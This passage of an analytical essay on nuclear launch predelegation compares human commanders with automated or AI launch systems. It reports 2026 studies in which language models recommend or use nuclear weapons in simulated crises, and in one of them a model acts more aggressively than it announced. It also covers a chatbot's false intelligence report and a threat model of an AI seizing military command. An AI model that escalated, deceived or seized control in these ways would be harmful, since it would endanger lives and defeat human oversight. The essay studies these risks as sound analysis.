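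The United States fits both propositions, but this supports them only weakly, because scholars largely built such theories on the American experience. Britain is a better test, and it fits the proposition about trust very well but the one about urgency badly. In 1954 the British chiefs of staff told Bomber Command that it could mobilize its nuclear force before ministers gave permission. Arceneaux points out that Britain gave officers the ability to use nuclear weapons before its leaders feared that a Soviet strike could destroy the force. British officers also kept that ability after the Soviet Union collapsed, when there was much less reason to hurry.

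India, which is not known to have given anyone advance authority, seems to fit neither proposition. It has had no military coup since independence in 1947, so Feaver's theory predicts that its leaders would trust the armed forces with usable weapons. It also has two nuclear-armed neighbors close enough to strike it with little warning. Yet civilians have kept tight control. According to the 2015 paper, the weapons need two codes entered at the same time, and the military command in charge of them needs approval even to deal directly with the civilian weapons scientists.

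Arceneaux concluded that Feaver had the effect of civil-military relations backwards, since coup-prone Pakistan delegated and stable India did not. Two countries are weak evidence for reversing a theory. The test also measured urgency by the balance of power, geography and variety of delivery systems, but left out the weapons' purpose, which was part of Feaver's definition. India originally planned to retaliate only after suffering a nuclear attack, so its leaders could wait. That may reconcile the Indian case with Feaver's proposition about urgency, but it does not explain why India trusted its officers so little.

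Pakistan is a weaker counterexample to Feaver's argument than it looks, because the argument is about leaders who fear that soldiers will use the weapons against them. Pakistan's army largely controls the nuclear program, so a general who gives a brigadier the ability to fire is not arming a political rival.

A broader problem is that the two propositions can conflict. Kim Jong Un, for example, has an urgent reason to delegate launch authority and good reason to distrust his generals. Feaver's theory provides no general rule for which proposition prevails in such cases, a question that Narang raised in an earlier book and Arceneaux quotes in his dissertation.

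### Narang on when states hand over control

Narang replied in 2019 that every state has to give somebody the ability to fire at some point, so the useful question is when. In doing so, he also corrected his own earlier work, which had sorted states into Feaver's two categories.

Both of Feaver's pressures are present in Pakistan, but distrust dominates in peacetime and urgency in a crisis. Arceneaux reached a similar view, and by 2021 he no longer described Pakistan's control as simply delegative.

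Narang divides states that delegate in peacetime into those that are confident in their safeguards, as the United States was during the Cold War, and those that would delegate because they feared losing contact after the first shot. He thinks complacency is the main danger for the confident states. His example is a 2007 flight from Minot, an American air base, to Louisiana, in which a bomber carried six nuclear-armed missiles that its crew did not know were live.

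China is at the other end, where the danger is that an attack could destroy the command system before it authorized a launch. Narang adds that one country can combine the two approaches, as India might if it kept tight central control over its land-based missiles but not its submarines.

The claim that every state delegates is slightly too strong, as Narang's own examples show. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and planned to reveal or test one if it was losing a war, to frighten the United States into helping. A test might have needed only scientists and a few support staff. Narang concedes that states with such plans may never give their armed forces the ability to use the weapons.

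Of the cases in the table, Cuba in 1962 fits Narang's account worst. Pliyev's troops had usable short-range weapons before the crisis began and still had them at its height, but Moscow tightened their permission to fire as the danger grew. Narang's framework tracks the ability to fire, so it would not capture this change. Narang also assumes that control usually loosens as a crisis deepens. Moscow tried to tighten it, as did the Joint Chiefs when they restricted air defenses in Florida that same month.

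Feaver seems to have accepted much of the argument about timing. Arceneaux supports the claim that all states must eventually delegate by citing a chapter he and Feaver wrote together. A review of the book containing that chapter (NDU Press, 2024) reports their finding that regional nuclear powers decide whether to delegate based on their own circumstances, rather than simply following the Cold War superpowers.

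Both theories are mainly about who can fire and deal little with written permission, so they explain the column on locks better than the columns on triggers and permitted responses. Triggers and permitted responses depended more on what leaders and their staffs managed to write down.

### How the rules tended to go wrong

Authority often spread downward because a general with advance authority faces the same problem as the president. An enemy can cut his communications too, and his authority is then useless unless somebody below him can act. Ellsberg describes this in the Pacific, where Admiral Felt had reportedly passed his authority on, though the account rests on one witness. Arceneaux reports that Mahmud Durrani, a retired Pakistani general, suggested in 2004 that military bases hold the authorization codes and that lower-level officers could put them together on a commander's instructions.

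Crises can add to the pressure. Feaver and Geers write that during the Cuban missile crisis General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, received authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces attacked Western Europe.

But launch authority does not always spread down the chain of command. Britain gave its fleet commander no equivalent of Bomber Command's authority, because submarines could wait for a surviving minister. Kennedy's locks took away many American units' existing ability to fire nuclear weapons in Europe without higher approval. Authority seems most likely to spread where radios are unreliable and the weapons are close to the front.

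Written conditions were another weak point. The political scientist Jordan Seng, whose argument Arceneaux uses, describes how procedures fixed in advance conflict with the unpredictability of real crises. Eisenhower's instructions were often too vague, for example in leaving a "major" force undefined, while the 1964 orders to strike the whole bloc were too rigid. Correcting one fault tends to produce the other. The 1968 change, for instance, left commanders to work out what a "limited" response was.

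North Korea's 2022 law has both faults, because it orders an automatic strike if the command system is in "danger", which is a vague condition. Pakistan's rule for succession is similarly vague. A legal provision reportedly lets its most senior military officer replace the prime minister as head of the National Command Authority if civilian leaders seem "incapacitated or compromised". This is usually harder for an officer to verify than a prime minister's death, because "compromised" could mean almost anything.

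Leaders also misunderstood their own systems, usually believing that control was tighter than it was. McNamara believed that working locks protected the Minuteman missiles. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, came to believe that he had gained the authority to act if Washington was destroyed, according to Feaver and Geers. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. No released version of Eisenhower's instructions allows this, because the instructions required an attack to have begun.

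LeMay may have been boasting, but Eisenhower's system depended on a few commanders sharing his understanding of the rules, and at least one of them had openly described a very different view.

Secrecy made such gaps harder to find. Feaver and Geers note that the government is supposed to publish presidential delegations of authority in the Federal Register, its official journal, but never published those for nuclear weapons. They accept that publishing too much would help an enemy defeat the system. Britain has shown that a government can acknowledge that an arrangement exists and still keep its details secret, which at least lets legislators ask about it.

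Publicity is not enough, though. North Korea published its law, but nobody there can safely criticize it. Insiders working in secret were still able to correct the American orders in 1968, but secrecy limited the number of people who might have noticed the problem earlier.

### What the absence of unauthorized use can show

No officer is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without authority. The Soviet evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but Podvig (2025) is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

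Chatham House observes that people in nuclear-armed countries commonly treat the decades without nuclear use as a vindication of deterrence, despite a series of close calls. Weiner (2023) contrasts two readings of those close calls. The usual one is that the system tends to fail safe, in that people calm down, safeguards work and decision-makers choose not to launch. The other, which Weiner attributes to the scholar Benoît Pelopidas, is that the world was lucky.

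No unauthorized launch has occurred in the seventy years since Eisenhower signed the first advance authorization in 1956, but that record alone does not settle how large the risk has been. If the chance of such a launch somewhere had been 1 percent each year, independently of other years, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 49 percent. At 4 percent a year, it would have been about 6 percent, which is unlikely but not absurd. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk, but it is not enough to distinguish a tiny risk from one that most people would find unacceptable.

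It is much better evidence about individual officers. If 1,000 crews had been able to fire throughout that period, a combined annual risk of 4 percent would mean a risk of about one in 25,000 per crew. Nearly every crew could be extremely reliable and the total risk still be too high.

Equipment also explains some of this record, since an officer with a locked bomb and no code shows little restraint by not using it. Submarine crews are a better test, because American crews could physically launch without a code from Washington until the 1990s and British crews still can. None has done so. This is good evidence that trained crews under normal discipline very rarely try to start a nuclear war, and it supports the Royal Navy's confidence in its officers against critics of its missing locks.

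But these crews served in peacetime or in crises that ended before any nuclear weapon exploded, so the conditions for the gravest kinds of predelegated use never arose. No American general lost contact with Washington after a nuclear attack, and no British captain had reason to open the prime minister's letter.

In *Politically unthinkable*, Michaels (2024) asks why planners' scenarios include nuclear use when no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. He suggests that the scenarios leave out how politically difficult it is to use them. If he is right, nuclear weapons have gone unused partly because leaders stopped crises before their commanders had to decide whether to use them.

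There is therefore no evidence about how a commander would perform after a nuclear attack. He might retaliate against the wrong country, or treat an accident as the start of a war. He might also refuse to retaliate when his instructions clearly called for it, a failure on the "always" side that his restraint in peacetime cannot reveal. Exercises can test whether he knows the procedure and whether messages get through, but everyone taking part knows that their country has not been attacked. Narang similarly argues that nobody can fully test the equipment of a command system meant to survive a nuclear attack until one happens.

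The closest evidence comes from one day in October 1962, when Soviet officers in and around Cuba thought a war might be starting and could not reach their superiors. The officers on the submarine B-59 did not fire, while Pliyev's deputies did, though they fired only a conventional missile.

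## How far the human precedent applies to machines

Leaders have repeatedly authorized other people to launch nuclear weapons under conditions they set in advance. One could argue that if this was acceptable, a machine that applies the same conditions should be acceptable too, because in both cases the leader decides early and a person or machine carries out the decision when the leader cannot. Lowther and McGiffin's plan for an American system depends on this kind of argument, since the president would approve every response beforehand.

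The closest human parallel is a British letter of last resort that orders retaliation, because it leaves the captain to determine only whether the government is gone. A program that listened for the same signals over the same number of days would do that part of the captain's job.

Even if people and machines are alike, the fact that leaders predelegated launch authority does not show that doing so was wise. Johnson's national security adviser called the instructions in force until 1968 dangerous. Feaver and Geers report that one of the main fears about predelegation was that it would make nuclear retaliation almost automatic, like the interlocking mobilizations of 1914 or the Soviet Dead Hand. Someone who thinks a launch machine would be no different from predelegation may therefore have reason to distrust both.

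Anyone who accepts some predelegation but rejects launch automation needs a reason to treat them differently. The reason might lie in how people and machines interpret vague instructions, whether they refuse mistaken orders, whether their errors are independent, how easily a leader can take authority back, or who is responsible afterward.

### Interpreting vague instructions

Eisenhower's instructions left a commander to judge what counted as a "major" attack and when time "clearly" did not permit a call to the president. An ordinary computer program cannot apply such vague words, so someone would have to replace "major" with a number of ships or warheads. This is partly an advantage, because the president would know exactly what he was approving and engineers could test the rule for bad results in thousands of simulated crises. The program would also apply the same rule everywhere, whereas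 LeMay and Eisenhower seem to have had very different ideas of what a commander could do.

The disadvantage is that the program would apply its number to cases that nobody had imagined. Eisenhower spent months finding such cases in the drafts, including the torpedoed carrier and the sunken gunboat, and he knew there were more. He could leave some of them to a human commander's common sense.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can apply an instruction in ordinary words to a new situation, but then the president no longer knows exactly what he has approved. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how such models behave in simulated nuclear decisions.

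### Two experiments with language models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis had to choose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Varying the state and some of the wording produced 9,514 prompts across all the scenarios. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. No answer was counted as correct, because the aim was to measure what the models chose and how much their choices varied.

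In the crisis scenarios, ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of the recommendations across models were for threats, and every model recommended actual use in under 2 percent of its answers.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. In three of the eight models, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when sentences were added to some prompts that put the state's survival at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

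A president who tested such a model once would therefore not know much about what it would do the next time. But the study may exaggerate the problem for a real launch system. The researchers shuffled the order of the options between runs and used a setting that allows random variation, which engineers could reduce. They also did not compare the results with human answers, so it is unclear whether a general who answered the same question five times would be more consistent.

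In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

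Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

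GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. If that reflects a real tendency, it is a serious problem for machines with predelegated authority, because they would have to act when time was running out. A model could pass months of tests without deadlines and then behave quite differently in the situation its instructions were written for.

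The evidence for such a tendency is thin, however. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story's. Each model's percentages are also based on only 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. Every game had a winner, and the models played leaders with assigned personalities, including an unpredictable one.

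The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because Payne counted whole games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A 2 percent chance per turn would add up to about 28 percent over a 16-turn game, roughly the average length. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the remaining difference probably comes from the models, the scenarios or the competitive game.

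Neither study gave a model written launch conditions and tested whether it followed them. The models were free to choose a policy, unlike a machine with predelegated authority. The results are better evidence about the judgment such a machine might use where its instructions were vague. They also apply to specific model versions, and AI companies have since released newer ones.

### Petrov and the refusal of mistaken orders

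Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Before ground radar could have confirmed an attack, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He did not trust the new system, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

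Petrov's case, often cited as proof that a human must stay in the loop, shows that a person can reject a machine's report by using knowledge the machine does not have. But Petrov had no authority to launch, and nobody had ordered him to. He reported his judgment up the chain of command, where others might also have doubted the alarm or waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

One case is also weak evidence of how often officers would reject a false alarm. Even if officers in Petrov's position rejected only one in twenty, a single observed case would have a 5 percent chance of being a rejection. The mistaken Soviet alert order of the mid-1970s, which nearly every command center ignored, is better evidence that officers can recognize mistakes. But Pliyev's deputies shot down an American plane in 1962 against orders. Arkhipov reportedly calmed the captain of B-59 that day, although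 he was aboard only by chance.

Willingness to refuse can also cause failures on the "always" side of the dilemma. An officer as skeptical as Petrov might have dismissed a real attack that began with a few missiles.

Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, and that test would have been easy to program. A rule to ignore any attack of fewer than 20 missiles would have rejected the alarm every time, and career concerns could not have influenced the program. But somebody has to think of such a rule before the false alarm, and an enemy who learned of it could start with 19 missiles. The rule would also have failed to reject the American false alarm of 1979, because the training tape that caused it simulated a large attack.

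A language model might notice reasons for doubt that no programmer had listed, but Payne's games suggest that it may then ignore them, as people also do. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure risked "biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later, it chose the expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned the campaign into all-out war.

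### Independent errors and copied errors

Rules that require two officers to agree work well only if the officers rarely make the same mistake at the same time. If two people each wrongly confirm an attack 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.01 percent of the time. Two copies of one program with the same error rate, given the same data, may both be wrong up to 1 percent of the time, so in the worst case the second copy adds no protection.

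If two checkers each err with probability p and the correlation between their errors is r, both err with probability p² + r × p × (1 − p). Real checkers usually fall between r = 0, where their errors are independent, and r = 1, where their errors always coincide.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a shared mistake about 11 times as likely. This matters for people too, because officers who trained together and look at the same radar screen do not make fully independent errors. The officers on B-59 had all been through the same heat and explosions. Copies of a machine usually make the same errors, so a fair comparison should also account for the errors that people sometimes share.

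Engineers could make two programs less likely to fail together by having different teams write them and giving them different sensors. They could also run both programs on a million simulated alarms and count the shared failures, which they couldn't do with two human officers. But the simulations might not reveal a flaw that both programs share, because no one has data from a real nuclear attack to base them on.

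Copies of a language model can give different answers when their settings allow randomness, so they do not always make the same errors. Jensen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek, and 78 percent of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. Requiring all five runs to agree would have blocked those recommendations. It would probably have restrained Gemini less, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

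Models from different developers might make better checks on one another. In the crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their choices. Yet seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea than when advising any other state. This shows that models from different companies can lean the same way, though the shared tendency need not be an error, since states have different nuclear strategies.

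Copied errors are sometimes an advantage. If either of two checkers can launch alone and each is wrong 1 percent of the time, two independent people will cause a mistaken launch 1.99 percent of the time, while two identical copies of a program will do so only 1 percent of the time. In a force of 1,000 independent crews, each with a one-in-25,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 4 percent a year. With 1,000 perfect copies of one equally reliable program, the chance would fall to 0.004 percent, but all 1,000 would launch together if it made a mistake. Because one mistaken nuclear launch could start a war, the lower chance is an argument for machines. But the argument holds only if the program is as reliable as a good crew, which nobody could confirm without a very long record of its use.

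### Taking authority back

The case for machines is probably strongest on keeping to the limits of delegated authority. Admiral Felt reportedly passed his authority down to his subordinates, and LeMay came to believe he had powers that no released document gave him. Software has no ambition or political opinions, and if it works as specified, it cannot expand its own authority. A president could set that authority to expire every midnight unless somebody renewed it, and the program could return control as soon as the link to Washington was restored.

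The condition that the machine works as specified is hard to meet. Ordinary programs have faults, and nobody writes a language model's behavior line by line. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. This suggests that officials should not rely on a model's own account of what it will do. It is not evidence that Claude would disobey its own government, because the game allowed deception and Claude was deceiving an opponent.

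An officer could also widen a machine's orders with a few keystrokes, by updating the target list or changing a threshold, and fewer people might notice than when an admiral sends new orders to every base. A government would have to control the people who maintain the software as closely as it controls commanders.

Software also cannot remove the basic difficulty with taking authority back, which is that predelegation exists for times when communications have failed. An enemy could try to forge a simple message that switches the machine off, but if the machine required stronger proof, a president with a damaged radio might be unable to stop it.

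A machine's speed makes a mistaken launch harder to prevent. A commander may spend 20 minutes satisfying himself that an attack has happened, and in that time someone may telephone to tell him it has not. A program that decides in two seconds leaves no time for that call. Engineers could add a delay. This would do little harm for submarines at sea, which are hard to find, but missiles in silos under attack could be destroyed before the delay ended.

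### Automatic response in cyber defense

It is easier to hand a decision to a machine when someone can undo its mistakes, as Feaver and Geers's comparison of nuclear and cyber defense shows. They find that both involve speed, surprise and technical knowledge that few political leaders have, but that a cyberattack may leave even less time. In most nuclear scenarios a commander with predelegated authority would have had some warning and time to think, whereas malicious code can do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence. They suggest that at that speed the counterpart of predelegation might be "the automated authority to respond".

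They consider some automation inevitable, especially for defending networks, and think leaders should find it easy to authorize purely defensive actions in advance. A program can discard hostile traffic without knowing who sent it. If it blocks harmless traffic, an administrator can usually restore it.

A counterattack is much harder to justify. The victim may not know who is responsible, and the computer sending the attack may also be doing legitimate work, perhaps for a hospital. After malicious code turned up on American military networks in 2008, the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide. Investigators could not establish exactly who had planted the code, but the ban did not require anyone to name an attacker. Feaver and Geers add that an aggressive counterattack would need so much human planning that there may be no need to authorize it in advance.

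Feaver and Geers also give reasons to doubt that cyber defense needs predelegation at all. Attackers usually work through many steps at human speed, even though their code may travel at nearly the speed of light, and defenders can stop them at several points. In their view, cyberattacks do not threaten the survival of the United States, at least not yet, and therefore do not create the always/never dilemma.

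The analogy with automatic blocking gives little support to automated nuclear retaliation. Both involve very short deadlines, but automatic blocking is acceptable mainly because a mistake does little harm. Missile defense with non-nuclear interceptors would be a closer match, since the main loss from a false alarm is the interceptor, though a nervous enemy might misread the launch.

Permission to automate defense might later expand beyond defense, as Eisenhower's predelegation did. His first authorization covered only air defense, but thirteen months later he approved one that included retaliation. Feaver and Geers think such expansion is even more likely with cyber weapons because they are less destructive.

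### Responsibility and the false report of 2026

If a general had wrongly started a nuclear war under Eisenhower's instructions, at least two people would have been responsible: the president who wrote the conditions and the general who judged that they had been met. With a machine, the president would have nobody to blame for misreading the rule. A good system would also record every signal and step, so investigators could reconstruct its decision. Human arrangements are less open. British officials destroy the letters of last resort unread, and reviewers still withhold parts of the American instructions from the 1950s.

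Even a complete record would not settle who was responsible. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* argues that tracing an AI's output back to its source is necessary but not enough for military accountability. The president would have approved the rule, but engineers would have turned it into software, contractors would have supplied the sensors, and a previous president might have chosen the thresholds. Each could plausibly blame another. People are also more careful with a decision when they expect to answer for it. A general would know that the judgment was his, even though there might be no court left to try him after a nuclear war.

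Responsibility can also become nominal when a person makes the decision. On September 18, 2026, CNN described such a case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it.

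Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

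CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war", but the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, the military headquarters for the region, had not answered questions about the incident when the story appeared.

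If CNN's account is right, people made every formal decision. An analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and officers ordered the preparations. But until the last check, they all relied on a machine's description of what was on the ship. The familiar format apparently made the report look like any other piece of intelligence. The year before, Shanahan had warned that AI-written material could shape a nuclear recommendation without the people in the final meeting knowing.

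Human analysts make serious mistakes even when no machine is involved, as when they missed the Soviet warheads in Cuba. People also caught this error, which is a point in favor of human control. But they had access to the original intelligence and time to examine it, and a president with ten minutes to answer a missile warning might have neither.

If commanders depend on AI to interpret warning data, predelegation to a person could work much like predelegation to a machine. Eisenhower wanted his commanders to know "in fact" that an attack had occurred. A commander today might rely on an AI-written summary of satellite and radar data to decide that it had. He would formally judge whether the condition had been met, but his judgment would rest mostly on the software's analysis. National pledges of human control over only the final decision would not rule this out.

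IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, describe how incentives, opaque systems and too much trust in computers can undermine military oversight that satisfies a human-in-the-loop rule in name. Intelligence agencies are nonetheless using AI for more of their work. In April 2026, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* quoted the agency's deputy director as expecting "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years.

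### Carrying nuclear safeguards over to military AI

Nuclear history may also offer ways to make military AI safer. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) proposes borrowing three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. The article is mainly about armed forces in general, such as drone fleets, rather than nuclear weapons.

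Torges points out that orders in today's armed forces pass through many people who can question or delay them, and who can refuse those that are clearly unlawful. Drones that follow a single piloted aircraft replace pilots who could have objected. If software also takes over the command posts above them, one person might eventually direct a whole force through machines that never object. A hacker, a coup plotter or an AI with aims of its own could then seize a decisive share of the force by compromising a few points near the top.

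The first safeguard, integrity of command, ensures that a force obeys only genuine orders, for example through cryptographic codes. The second, containment, limits how much of the force any one part of the command network can control and avoids a weakness common to all of it. The third, soundness of command, checks the order itself, either by requiring a second person's agreement or by having units refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

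Torges expects commanders to want the first two, because they protect the commander's control, and to resist the third, because it limits that control. The nuclear record supports the prediction about resistance but suggests that the prediction about the first two is optimistic. By Blair's account, the Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman codes to zeros that every crew knew, and the Royal Navy refused coded locks. Both gave priority to being able to launch. Armed forces that fear losing contact in a war may treat authentication for drones the same way.

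Containment would help with copied errors, since a fault in one program would not spread to units that ran a different one. But an armed force would have to pay for several systems and train people on all of them, losing much of the saving that made automation attractive. Containment also works better for drones than for nuclear weapons, because a country could survive losing control of a tenth of its drones, while a mistaken launch of a tenth of a large nuclear arsenal would kill millions of people.

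Nuclear command systems are a poor model for ensuring that orders from the top are sound. Neither an American president nor a British prime minister needs anyone's agreement to order a launch, so neither system has a second vote at that level to copy. The two-officer rules further down the chain of command mostly check that an order is genuine, not that it is wise.

Machines might do better than people at refusing clearly unlawful orders, because they would not fear punishment. But every copy of a program would apply the same test of what is unlawful, so if one copy wrongly obeyed an order, the others probably would too. Whoever controlled the software could also remove the ability to refuse with a single update, whereas a president planning a coup would have to win over or replace many officers.
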